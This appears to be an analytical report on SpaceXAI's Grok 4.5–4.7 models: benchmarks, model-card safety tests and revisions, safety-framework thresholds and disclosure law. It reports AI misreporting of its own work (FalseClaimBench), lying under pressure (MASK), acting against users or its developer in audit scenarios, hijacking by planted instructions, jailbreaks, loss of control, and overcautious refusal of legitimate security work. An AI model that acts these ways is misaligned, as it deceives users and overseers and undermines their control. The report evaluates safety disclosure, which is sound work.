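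Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rose from 35 percent for Grok 4.3 to 52 percent for Grok 4.5. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4.3 did not answer 65 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 25 percent of those, or about 16. Grok 4.5 did not answer 48 correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 54 percent of those, or about 26.

| Per 100 questions | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
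| Correct | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong | 16 | 26 |
| Declined | 49 | 22 |

The AA-Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. It rose from 18 to 26, so by that measure the newer model is better.

The table also shows, though most coverage missed it, that Grok 4.5's answers were about as reliable as Grok 4.3's. Grok 4.3 answered 51 questions and got 16 wrong, or 32 percent, while Grok 4.5 answered 78 and got 26 wrong, or 33 percent. But Grok 4.5 got worse at declining to answer when it didn't know. It guessed more often than not in such cases, whereas Grok 4.20 had set a record in March for declining.

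How much this matters depends on the job. If a coding agent invents a function name, the program usually fails to run, which exposes the mistake. No similar failure exposes an invented court case in a legal memo, and SpaceXAI and Cursor were also selling Grok 4.5 for that kind of work.

SpaceXAI's model card reports a hallucination rate of 0.98 percent, compared with 1.14 for GPT-5.5 and 3.35 for Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI asked the model for information, had a separate grader look for unsupported claims in its responses, and included correct responses in the total. Counted this way, Artificial Analysis' rate would be 26 percent instead of 54. The rest of the difference must come mainly from Artificial Analysis' questions, which were chosen to be hard, and perhaps from web search. The card describes its test in a chapter on search and factuality but doesn't make clear whether the model could look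 things up. Users may see errors at roughly SpaceXAI's rate on ordinary questions but should expect far more on obscure ones.

### Developers' trials

Programmers who tried the model in its first days mostly agreed with the benchmarks, and their opinions varied about as much as the benchmark results. A year earlier, the technology publication Every had found that Grok 4 tested well but wasn't useful enough for its engineers to work with daily. In Every's *From Doing to Tending* (2026), one tester, Mike Taylor, ranks Grok 4.5 slightly above Opus 4.8 because it completed every step of an assignment, while Opus 4.8 stopped early or skipped parts. His colleague Kieran Klaassen ran it through a full cycle of planning, building and reviewing software and placed it around Opus 4.5 or 4.6. He thought it fell short of the best models but was still good enough for many jobs.

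Osmani collected other people's experiences along with his own. Gene Kim got noticeably better results on an advanced engineering task, but the model also invented some Python errors. Another developer used it to remove a styling library from a project. Osmani had been sceptical of earlier Groks but considered this one competitive at real coding, although it did poorly on his Rubik's cube puzzles. He recommended it for fast, lower-stakes work.

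Matt Holt, the author of the web server Caddy, ran the trial that drew the most argument. In BoumTAC's Hacker News thread, *Grok 4.5*, he wrote that Grok had done best of three models at building an iPhone app for cycling, and that Claude had given up on native code and produced a web page. Several developers found this hard to believe, since they had built native iPhone apps with Opus. Holt's app is decent evidence that Grok 4.5 could do the job. But he hadn't named the Claude model he used, and a small one might well have failed where Opus 4.8 would not, so the trial is poor evidence against Opus.

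Theo, a developer and YouTuber to whom Cursor had given early access, reported a more specific weakness after a day of use, according to YouTube Summaries' *Grok 4.5* (2026). He found the model poor at dividing a large job among sub-agents, which are further copies of a model working on separate parts, and it got stuck when a program stopped responding. None of the coding benchmarks in the model card tests this kind of delegation directly. The model did find most of the security problems that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had found in his product, and it coped well with vague and overlapping instructions. These trials were all small and informal, and people who had early access or were already curious about Grok are not a random sample of programmers.

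### Later tests

Grok 4.5 held fourth place for about a day. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and by 17 July three newer models had passed Grok 4.5 on the Intelligence Index: GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, Kimi K3 from Moonshot with 57 and GPT-5.6 Terra with 55. On the Coding Agent Index, Sol led with 80 and Terra had 77, while Grok 4.5 was still only four points behind Sol.

Artificial Analysis later tested Grok 4.5 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, which has harder tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives it a score of 39, which can't be compared with the 54 from July. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, scored 32 at its high-effort setting. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.5 completed 11 percent of the tasks and Sonnet 5 completed 5 percent, although Grok had scored 83 percent on version 2.1. The average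 cost of a task on the index had risen to $1.04, partly because Grok 4.5 now used about 27,000 output tokens per task, up from 14,000. SpaceXAI had meanwhile cut the price of cached input from $0.50 to $0.30 per million tokens. The model was also slower than at launch. SpaceXAI had advertised 80 tokens per second, and Artificial Analysis now measured 52.

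## Safety testing and disclosure for Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 with charts of its coding scores but no model card. The card is dated 14 July, so customers could use the model for six days before they could read its safety test results. The card gives no reason for the delay.

Six days was quick for this company. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), and added one only later. Its card for Grok 4.20 is dated 7 April 2026, when the model was already in the company's apps.

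Park (2026) made the sharpest complaint in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, arguing that people building autonomous agents "need to know the failure modes" and that SpaceXAI was not telling them. The article is poor evidence of what experts thought, because it appeared on Forkast, a news site whose writers seem to be AI programs. Osmani, who liked the model, made the same point more gently in launch week, saying he wanted SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and governance.

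### The revision of 20 July

SpaceXAI replaced the card six days after publishing it. Grok 4.5's own safety scores stayed the same, but several things around them changed.

| Item | Card of 14 July | Revision of 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5's rank on CyberGym, a hacking test | First of three | Third of six |
| Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Rivals on FalseClaimBench, an honesty test | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2 | Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2 |
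| Conditions for the weapons-knowledge test | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
| Model credited with 44% on DeepSWE 1.1 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.2 |
| Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, a web search test | 85.3% | 38.4% |

The most important correction is to the results for CyberGym, which measures how many known software flaws an agent can reproduce. SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.5 without its safeguards and got 80.4 percent. In the first version, SpaceXAI listed Opus 4.8 at zero, with a footnote explaining that Anthropic's models had refused to try, so the zero didn't measure the model's ability. For the revision, SpaceXAI took rivals' scores from their developers' own cards, using results without safeguards where it could. In the revised chart, Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6 percent) scored higher than Grok.

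Both versions report the same weapons-knowledge scores, to a tenth of a point, but describe the test in opposite ways. Safeguards would probably have blocked at least a few of the questions, so the first description was most likely a mistake.

The revision also corrects the mislabelled 44 percent on DeepSWE 1.1 but introduces a new error. The new DeepSearchQA figures for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 match their scores on RelBench, a different test, so someone evidently copied them into the wrong chart. Dropping GPT-5.5 from FalseClaimBench widened Grok's lead over the next-best model from 19 points to 25, and SpaceXAI gives no reason for the change.

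### What SpaceXAI measured

| Test | What the figure counts | Grok 4.5 | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known software flaws reproduced, safeguards off | 80.4% | Public |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory problems solved | 65.5% | Public |
| WMDP, biology / chemistry | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge answered correctly | 90.9% / 87.3% | Public |
| HackerBench | Harmful or dual-use hacking requests carried out | 7.8% | Internal |
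| General refusals | Harmful requests answered | 1.1% | Internal |
| Jailbreaks | Forbidden requests answered under adversarial prompts | 0.73% | Internal |
| Child safety | Harmful requests answered | 0.0% | Internal |
| Self-harm | Conversations with no refusal or redirection to help | 0.5% | Internal |
| Weapons refusals, biology / chemistry | Dangerous queries refused | 97.9% / 96.7% | Internal |
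| Weapons refusals, radiological and nuclear | Dangerous queries refused | 97.9% | Public |
| FalseClaimBench | Reports on its own work that were fully true | 84% | Internal |
| MASK-Rectified | Lies told under pressure | 0.67% | Altered public test |
| Sycophancy | Average loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 0.01% | Internal |
| Epistemic bias | Slanted or opinionated answers on contentious issues | 20.4% | Internal |

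Most of the public tests measure what the model could do without safeguards, and nearly all the tests of the safeguards are internal. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests of dangerous ability fairly closely, but they have to rely on SpaceXAI's claims about most of the safeguards.

Grok 4.5 did better on virology than its predecessors. Grok 4.20 scored 54 percent in April, against a human baseline of 22 percent in its card, though xAI warned there that such baselines probably underestimate specialists working in their own narrow field. Scores on the multiple-choice questions did not rise, and the chemistry score fell by about three points. Grok 4.5 therefore appears to be no better than Grok 4.20 at recalling hazardous facts but better at diagnosing failed experiments, which is arguably the more useful ability for someone attempting dangerous work.

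On HackerBench, the most relevant safeguard test for a coding model, Grok 4.5 complied with about one in 13 of the requests it should have refused, seven times its compliance rate for harmful requests in general. Some of these requests were borderline or dual-use, meaning they could serve either an attacker or a defender, which the revised card makes clearer than the original. The model wrongly refused at most about 1 percent of the benign requests.

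The jailbreak figure looks reassuring, but it is an average over single prompts, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.73 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0073)^{100} \approx 0.52.$$

Real attempts are not independent. Most requests probably fail however often someone repeats them, and a few succeed reliably, so this only illustrates how a small rate can add up. Oddly, the model complied less often under attack (0.73 percent) than without one (1.1 percent). The two tests must use different requests, so the gap doesn't show how much an attack helps.

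### Honesty

FalseClaimBench tests whether agents report their work truthfully. An agent may say that it fixed a bug and ran the tests when it only fixed the bug, which wastes programmers' time. SpaceXAI compares each report with the state of the files and calculates the share of reports that are entirely true. Grok 4.5 scored 84 percent, the best result in the card, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65 and Opus 4.8 at 59, but about one in six of its reports still contained something false. SpaceXAI wrote the test and could also have trained Grok 4.5 to avoid this kind of failure, so the model's lead needs independent confirmation.

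Grok 4.5 appears to do much better than Grok 4.20 on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Grok 4.20 did so 27 percent of the time. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, which is reasonable because a model playing a villain on request isn't deceiving anyone. But without a score for Grok 4.20 under the new grading, it is impossible to tell how much more honest Grok 4.5 is.

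The sycophancy figure is the net loss of accuracy after a misleading hint, so answers that got better could offset answers that got worse. Grok 4.20's card instead reported the share of answers that changed, which was 4 percent.

SpaceXAI calls the 20.4 percent bias rate "contained" but gives no rival's score for comparison. Axios quoted Musk at the launch calling the model "maximally truth-seeking".

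### SpaceXAI's case for light safeguards

SpaceXAI writes in the card's introduction, "We do not restrict use of our model in any legitimate use case." It describes its safeguards as precise and non-intrusive, and says it wants to protect work such as scientific research and securing critical infrastructure. It also promises never to quietly pass a request to a different model. This appears to be a criticism of Anthropic, since the revised card marks most of Fable 5's scores "with fallback".

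The argument has some force in cybersecurity. Defenders often have to reproduce a flaw to fix it, and a model that refuses doesn't help them. Opus 4.8's zero in the first version was a misleading measure of its ability, but it fairly illustrated how a cautious model can fail a legitimate user. But organisations are often slow to install fixes, so a model that can reproduce known flaws is also useful to attackers. SpaceXAI's policy depends on the model being able to distinguish defenders from attackers.

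SpaceXAI says it paired harmful prompts with benign ones to guard against excessive refusal, but the card gives a wrongful-refusal rate only for HackerBench. It gives none for chemistry, biology or ordinary chat, even though the company says it aims to avoid needless refusals.

### What the card leaves out

The April card for Grok 4.20 is shorter than the one for Grok 4.5 but covers several risks that the later card omits.

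| Test | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful multi-step tasks carried out as an agent (AgentHarm) | 30% | – |
| Agent hijacked by instructions planted in its material (AgentDojo) | 33% | – |
| Acted against the user in scenarios designed to provoke it | 14% | – |
| Acted against xAI in such scenarios | 4% | – |
| Won a game of manipulating another model (MakeMeSay) | 8% | – |

The first two omissions are the hardest to justify. Grok 4.20 did badly on both tests, and SpaceXAI was selling Grok 4.5 mainly as an agent that reads other people's files and runs commands. HackerBench covers some harmful agent work, but only hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, has a section on planted instructions. According to Park, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also describes the model taking destructive actions and going beyond what users asked for. Of the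 problems Park lists, the Grok 4.5 card includes a test only for false claims about completed work.

The third and fourth rows come from what xAI called an alignment audit, in which an automated tool builds scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The audit was part of a chapter on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. The Grok 4.5 card has no such chapter. Its tests of honesty and sycophancy overlap with the old chapter, but it doesn't cover sabotage. It has a chapter on how well the model can do SpaceXAI's own AI research, including work on training future versions of itself. SpaceXAI presents this ability purely as a strength.

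For Grok 4.20, xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test its refusals and look for deception and scheming. xAI didn't name the evaluators or publish their findings. The Grok 4.5 card mentions no outside safety testing. The US government may still have tested the model. Under an agreement reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can evaluate xAI's models before release, but no public record shows whether it did so for Grok 4.5.

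### Thresholds that disappeared

SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's biological and chemical knowledge as "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. The version of the company's safety framework that took effect on 30 June, eight days before the model's release, refers to thresholds and risk tiers but contains no numbers (xAI, 2026).

The previous version, from December 2025, set two limits for releasing a model: it had to answer less than 5 percent of restricted biology and chemistry queries, and lie less than half the time on MASK (xAI, 2025). Grok 4.5 would have met both. It failed to refuse 2.1 percent of dangerous biology queries and 3.3 percent of chemistry ones, though these may not be the same queries the limit refers to. Its MASK result was far below the limit, even allowing for easier grading.

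xAI had broken its 50 percent MASK limit before. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, a week after publishing the limit. xAI argued that the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the journalist Rocket Drew noted that California's new AI safety law would require the largest developers to follow their own policies. A framework without numbers is much harder to break, although there is no evidence that xAI removed them for that reason.

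The new framework covers four main areas of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The card discusses the first two at length, the third briefly and the fourth not at all. The framework also makes safety evaluations a "precondition for release". It requires the company to document the results but sets no deadline for publishing them, so the late card is consistent with it, provided SpaceXAI had finished the tests by 8 July. The card gives results for the final version of the model but doesn't give dates for the tests.

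In its 2025 framework, xAI wrote that its models were below the level of a human professional at cyberattacks and that it relied on basic refusals. But by June 2026, it considered leading models with agent software capable enough to give attackers meaningful help.

### What the law required

California's SB 53 is the law most relevant to the six-day gap. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. The report covers basic facts, including the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as SpaceX, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outsiders took part. A model card can serve as the report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The state's Attorney General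 can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

A late model card is not automatically a violation, because a developer can publish the required information in another document. The law also may not cover Grok 4.5. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later training. If V9-Medium has 420 billion active parameters, the high end of the range estimated from comparable models, its main run would have needed about 40 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. If it has 46 billion, the run would have needed about 360 trillion, which is implausible. SpaceXAI has published neither the active parameter count nor an exact token count, though it calls Grok a frontier model in its framework.

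If the law applies, the card's contents may matter more than its date. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quoted in its 2025 framework, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one possible cause, alongside weapons and unsupervised cyberattacks or other serious crimes. If the card has no loss-of-control assessment, xAI would need to provide one in another document.

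The European Union's AI Act requires disclosures comparable to California's, but to regulators rather than the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Grok 4.5 was unavailable in the EU on 8 July. SpaceXAI did have to publish its training-data summary, but Maynard found no public reaction to it from the European Commission, its AI Office or any named independent expert.

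No regulator seems to have publicly objected to the gap. California and xAI were already in court over another disclosure law, which requires developers to reveal information about their training data. xAI sued to block that law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A lower court refused to suspend the law. On 15 July, the day after the model card's date, the Attorney General asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

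### Outside evidence and the December commitment

Independent tests of Grok 4.5's usefulness also provided some evidence about its behaviour. Artificial Analysis found that when the model didn't know an answer, it guessed more often than it declined to respond. handyai noted that it broke more rules than Opus 4.8 in simulated office work. Both results are relevant to whether it can work safely as an agent without supervision, but neither shows how well its safeguards prevent deliberate misuse.

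In September 2026, xAI and five other companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that included independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls.

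They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is close to the loss-of-control testing missing from the Grok 4.5 card.

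The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. SpaceX could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone audits a Grok model.

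## Later Grok models, August to December 2026

Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's best model for only five weeks. Grok 4.6, which uses the same foundation model, replaced it on 12 August. Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September and uses a larger foundation model. Musk has also announced Grok 4.8, and Grok 5 is long overdue.

| Model | Reported parameters | Dates Musk gave | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
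| Grok 4.6 | 1.5T | – | Released 12 August |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1T | Early September, then 12 September | Released 21 September |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5T | Reinforcement learning from mid-September | In reinforcement learning by 10 November |
| Grok 5 | 6T | End of 2025, early 2026, end of 2026 | Not released |

### Grok 4.6 and the gains from further training

In its filing for the European Union, SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.6 a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places it in the company's "1.5T-scale model family". That phrase gives some official support for the size of V9-Medium, for which Musk's posts had been the only source.

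SpaceXAI ran the new model's supplemental training for longer than Grok 4.5's, with an improved recipe, more engineering texts and model-written material on reasoning. Grok 4.5 then produced worked examples for the new model to learn from, and automated checks removed the bad ones. The reinforcement learning included new environments for web development, computer-aided design and speeding up the code that runs on AI chips.

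The card compares the two models, at the same effort setting, on 14 tests of coding, office work and engineering. Grok 4.6 did better on all of them. These are the coding results, in percent, with two Anthropic models for comparison.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7 | 69.9 | – | – |
| APEX-SWE | 53.6 | 56.4 | 43.9 | 63.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
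| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 43.5 |

Grok 4.6 scored about six points higher than Grok 4.5 on average. On DeepSWE 1.1 it gained twelve points in the common harness, where Grok 4.5 had scored below Opus 4.8, so Grok 4.6 depended less on SpaceXAI's own software for a good result.

SWE-Marathon, which tests projects that take hours, is the exception. In July's card, Grok 4.5 led Opus 4.8 on it by 29 percent to 26. On version 1.1, Grok 4.5 scored about the same, but Opus 4.8 rose to 48.8. Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 by only 2.5 points. July's near-tie therefore seems to have slightly overstated how well Grok 4.5 compared with Opus 4.8. With the newer figures for SWE-Marathon, APEX-SWE and DeepSWE 1.1, the average over July's nine coding tests goes from level to a 1.4-point lead for Opus.

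Grok 4.6 scored 70.8 percent on CursorBench at its highest effort setting, beating every other model tested. But it started from Grok 4.5's parameters, so it inherited whatever that model had learned from the leaked snapshot of Cursor's codebase, even if Cursor had removed the snapshot from later training data. Grok 4.6 therefore had the same unfair advantage as Grok 4.5, unless version 3.2 of the benchmark no longer draws on that codebase.

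### What the independent tests showed

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just ahead of Kimi K3. Anthropic was the only company to score higher, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) treated the release as a return to the elite for a company "long stuck in AI's second tier".

Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3, which was probably built on V8-small. Eighteen of those points came with Grok 4.5, and the other five came from the additional training. So at least a fifth of the improvement since May came without added parameters. The true share is probably much higher, because better data and reinforcement learning also contributed to the first 18 points.

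The gains were largest in multi-step work. On the simulated bank's customer service, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7 percent, up from 33 for Grok 4.5. On professional tasks, the card puts it 227 Elo points ahead of Grok 4.5, so a judge should prefer its work about 79 percent of the time. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported that on 20 August Musk shared a post showing Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 tied for first place, at 59, on Artificial Analysis's separate index of agentic tasks.

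Grok 4.6 cost $0.84 per task on the Intelligence Index, up from the $0.31 that Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured for Grok 4.5 in July. The input and output prices were unchanged, but SpaceXAI raised the price of a million cached tokens from $0.30 to $0.50. That increase is too small to explain a cost 2.7 times as high, so Grok 4.6 probably also used many more tokens, unless the August update to the index had made the tasks longer. Some of the five-point gain may therefore have come from using more tokens per task. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Grok still took half as many turns as its main rival, Opus 5, and used a quarter of the input tokens.

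SpaceXAI dated the model card 12 August, the day of the release, so customers did not have to wait six days for it again. But it had to revise the card again five days later, correcting four sets of results, including those for self-harm and HackerBench. The new card still has no chapter on loss of control and no test of agents hijacked by planted instructions. It also drops FalseClaimBench, which tests whether an agent reports its own work truthfully, and on which Grok 4.5 had done better than its rivals.

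### Was Grok 4.7 the 2T model?

In July Musk said that a 2T model would finish its initial training in the last days of the month and would be better than the 1.5T model "in every way", according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). This model was almost certainly the foundation of Grok 4.7, whose size Musk later gave as 2.1 trillion parameters, as The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reported. The timing also fits. A run that ended in late July would have left about seven weeks for the later training stages, and those stages had taken six weeks for V9-Medium. The 2.5T model behind Grok 4.8, the nearest alternative in size, was still in its main training run in mid-September.

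SpaceXAI has not confirmed the connection or the size. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) mentions only a "new, larger base model".

Basenor also gave August as the expected release month but attributed this to background reporting, so it may never have been Musk's date. The model still came later than Musk himself predicted. Around 13 August he said it was three to four weeks away, and in early September he said it was ten days away, or about 12 September. SpaceXAI released it nine days after that.

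This time Musk gave a reason, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026): reinforcement learning had probably penalized long responses too heavily. The model gave up too early on hard tasks and did not check its work rigorously.

It is easy to see how a penalty could do this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a solved task, minus a charge $\lambda$ for every thousand tokens. If the model needs another $n$ thousand tokens to have a chance $p$ of solving the task, continuing pays off only when

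$$p > \lambda n.$$

Without a length penalty, training gives a model no incentive to be brief. With $\lambda = 0.005$, another 50,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.25, so training teaches the model to abandon any task on which its chance of success is below 25 percent. Using 10,000 tokens to check an answer reduces the reward by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. SpaceXAI has not published its actual penalty, so these numbers are only an illustration.

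### Grok 4.7's results

Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". SpaceXAI's own launch table contradicts him.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (long coding tasks) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
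| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (Elo) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of the seven tests but Fable 5.1 on only three. The table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, which appears only in some of SpaceXAI's charts. Astra did better than Grok 4.7 on EEBench, as Deutscher noted, and worse on GDPval, the test of professional tasks.

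The table overstates the improvement over Grok 4.6, because SpaceXAI mostly ran the new model at "xhigh" effort, which lets a model reason for longer, and the old one at "high". In August the company had published an EEBench score of 60 percent for Grok 4.6 at xhigh. Grok 4.7 scored four points higher than that, while the table shows a gain of eleven. The fairest coding comparison in the table is DeepSWE, where both models ran at high effort and Grok 4.7 gained 5.8 points. Effort is unlikely to explain most of the 17.7-point gain on Terminal-Bench, since the higher setting had raised Grok 4.6's scores on DeepSWE and CursorBench by only about one point each.

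The larger foundation model can't account for much of this by itself. Grok 4.7 has 40 percent more parameters than V9-Medium, which alone should lower the loss by about 1.7 percent, according to the fitted law in *Towards Principled Design*. SpaceXAI also gave it a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted toward problems that take many hours. The biggest gain was in terminal work of that kind, so the extra reinforcement learning probably contributed more than the extra parameters. No one has published a test of the new foundation model on its own, and its training data may also have improved.

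SpaceXAI chose CursorBench 4.0 for the chart at the top of its announcement. Cursor wrote the benchmark, and SpaceX had owned Cursor since 14 August, so the company was judging its model on its own test. The scores don't look rigged, since Fable 5.1 leads Grok 4.7 by more than five points. SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.7 as good value for money. It cost an average of $4.69 per task, according to Deutscher, less than Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol at their most expensive settings. A new foundation model gave Cursor a chance to keep its codebase out of the training data from the start, but SpaceXAI didn't say in the announcement whether Cursor had done so.

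### Cost and factual reliability

SpaceXAI kept the price at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, but Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that in independent tests the model wrote so much more per task that its cost roughly doubled at the highest effort setting. Musk had promised better token efficiency. The fix for the length penalty may well have caused the increase, because a model that no longer stops early writes more.

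Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, warns that at a 19.6 percent success rate on the legal benchmark, a firm should plan on about five runs per success, each with 81,000 output tokens, and that the costs "add up fast". At $6 per million tokens, though, the output for five runs costs about $2.40. Input tokens would add to that, but paying a lawyer to find out which run succeeded would cost far more. The five-run estimate also assumes that a task that fails once has the same chance of success the next time, but a task beyond the model's ability will probably fail on all five runs.

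On AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, Cross relays an accuracy of 47 percent and a hallucination rate of 29 percent for Grok 4.7.

| Per 100 questions | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 47 |
| Wrong | 26 | 15 |
| Declined | 22 | 38 |

Grok 4.7 was wrong in about a quarter of the answers it gave, compared with a third for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI had therefore reversed much of the earlier model's tendency to guess. The lower accuracy is surprising, because larger models usually know more. Grok 4.7 may have declined some questions it could have answered, and Artificial Analysis may have changed the test since July.

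### New safeguards

SpaceXAI wrote that it had built "an entirely new safeguard stack" for Grok 4.7. The model complied with 3.3 percent of risky dual-use prompts, or about one in 30, on version 0.3 of HackerBench. Grok 4.5 had complied with one in 13 on an earlier version. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test and its contents had changed between the two versions, so the improvement is plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm. The company also reports the top score, 62.4 percent, on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio.

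The company also began inviting selected cybersecurity partners to use the model's "red-team capabilities", meaning its ability to act as an attacker, for defensive research. In July SpaceXAI had said that it did not restrict any legitimate use. Defensive research is surely legitimate, so limiting this access to invited partners moves the company toward the more cautious approach it had criticised.

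### Grok 4.8 and Grok 5

On 14 September Musk said that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish its main training that week and start reinforcement learning. On 10 November he said it had entered reinforcement learning and that a limited rollout would follow, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

He attributed part of the delay to a rewrite of the company's software. SpaceXAI had replaced JAX, a Google library for training neural networks, and SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with its own systems in C and C++. It had also heavily revised the examples for fine-tuning. Custom software can get more work out of the same chips, so the rewrite might benefit several models, but it evidently delayed Grok 4.8 by some weeks.

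Grok 5 has slipped much further. Musk first promised it for the end of 2025. According to IBTimes UK, he told investors in November 2025 to expect it in early 2026 and said it would be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin". CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, says the latest target is before the end of 2026. It adds that Grok 5 should handle text, images, video and audio, and that Musk wants to train it on data SpaceX has collected over about 25 years.

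Grok 5 is unlikely to be released in 2026 because time is short. V9-Medium came out 44 days after Musk announced that its training had finished. At that pace, Grok 5 would have had to finish training by 17 November to come out on 31 December, and Musk does not seem to have announced that it did. Memory is not an obvious obstacle, since storing Grok 5's 6 trillion parameters at one byte each would take at least 21 GB300 chips, which fit comfortably in one rack.

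### The monthly models and the V8-small weights

On 28 June Musk said that new models "completely trained from scratch" would come out every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The main Grok releases since then have not kept to that schedule.

| Month | Release | New foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Grok 4.5 | Yes, though it had finished its main training before the pledge |
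| August | Grok 4.6 | No |
| September | Grok 4.7 | Yes |
| October | None | – |
| November | None | – |

That is two months out of five. Musk made the promise while announcing Grok 4.5, so most readers would have taken him to mean models of that kind, though he might also count smaller ones, such as the speech model SpaceXAI released in September. The pledge was always ambitious. SpaceXAI could start several main training runs in parallel, as it had by April, but each model still needed weeks of reinforcement learning afterwards.

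In May, Machine Heart relayed Musk's promise to open-source V8-small, the 0.5T model, later in 2026, which gives him until 31 December. Whether SpaceXAI has published the weights yet is unclear. With the weights, programmers could run the model on two GB300 chips, and researchers could check its size and count its active parameters. Rivals would gain little, because SpaceXAI has already replaced the model three times.

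### Grok's position in December

Grok 4.7 still appears to be SpaceXAI's best available model. Voss (2026) treated it as the current model on 30 November in *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders*.
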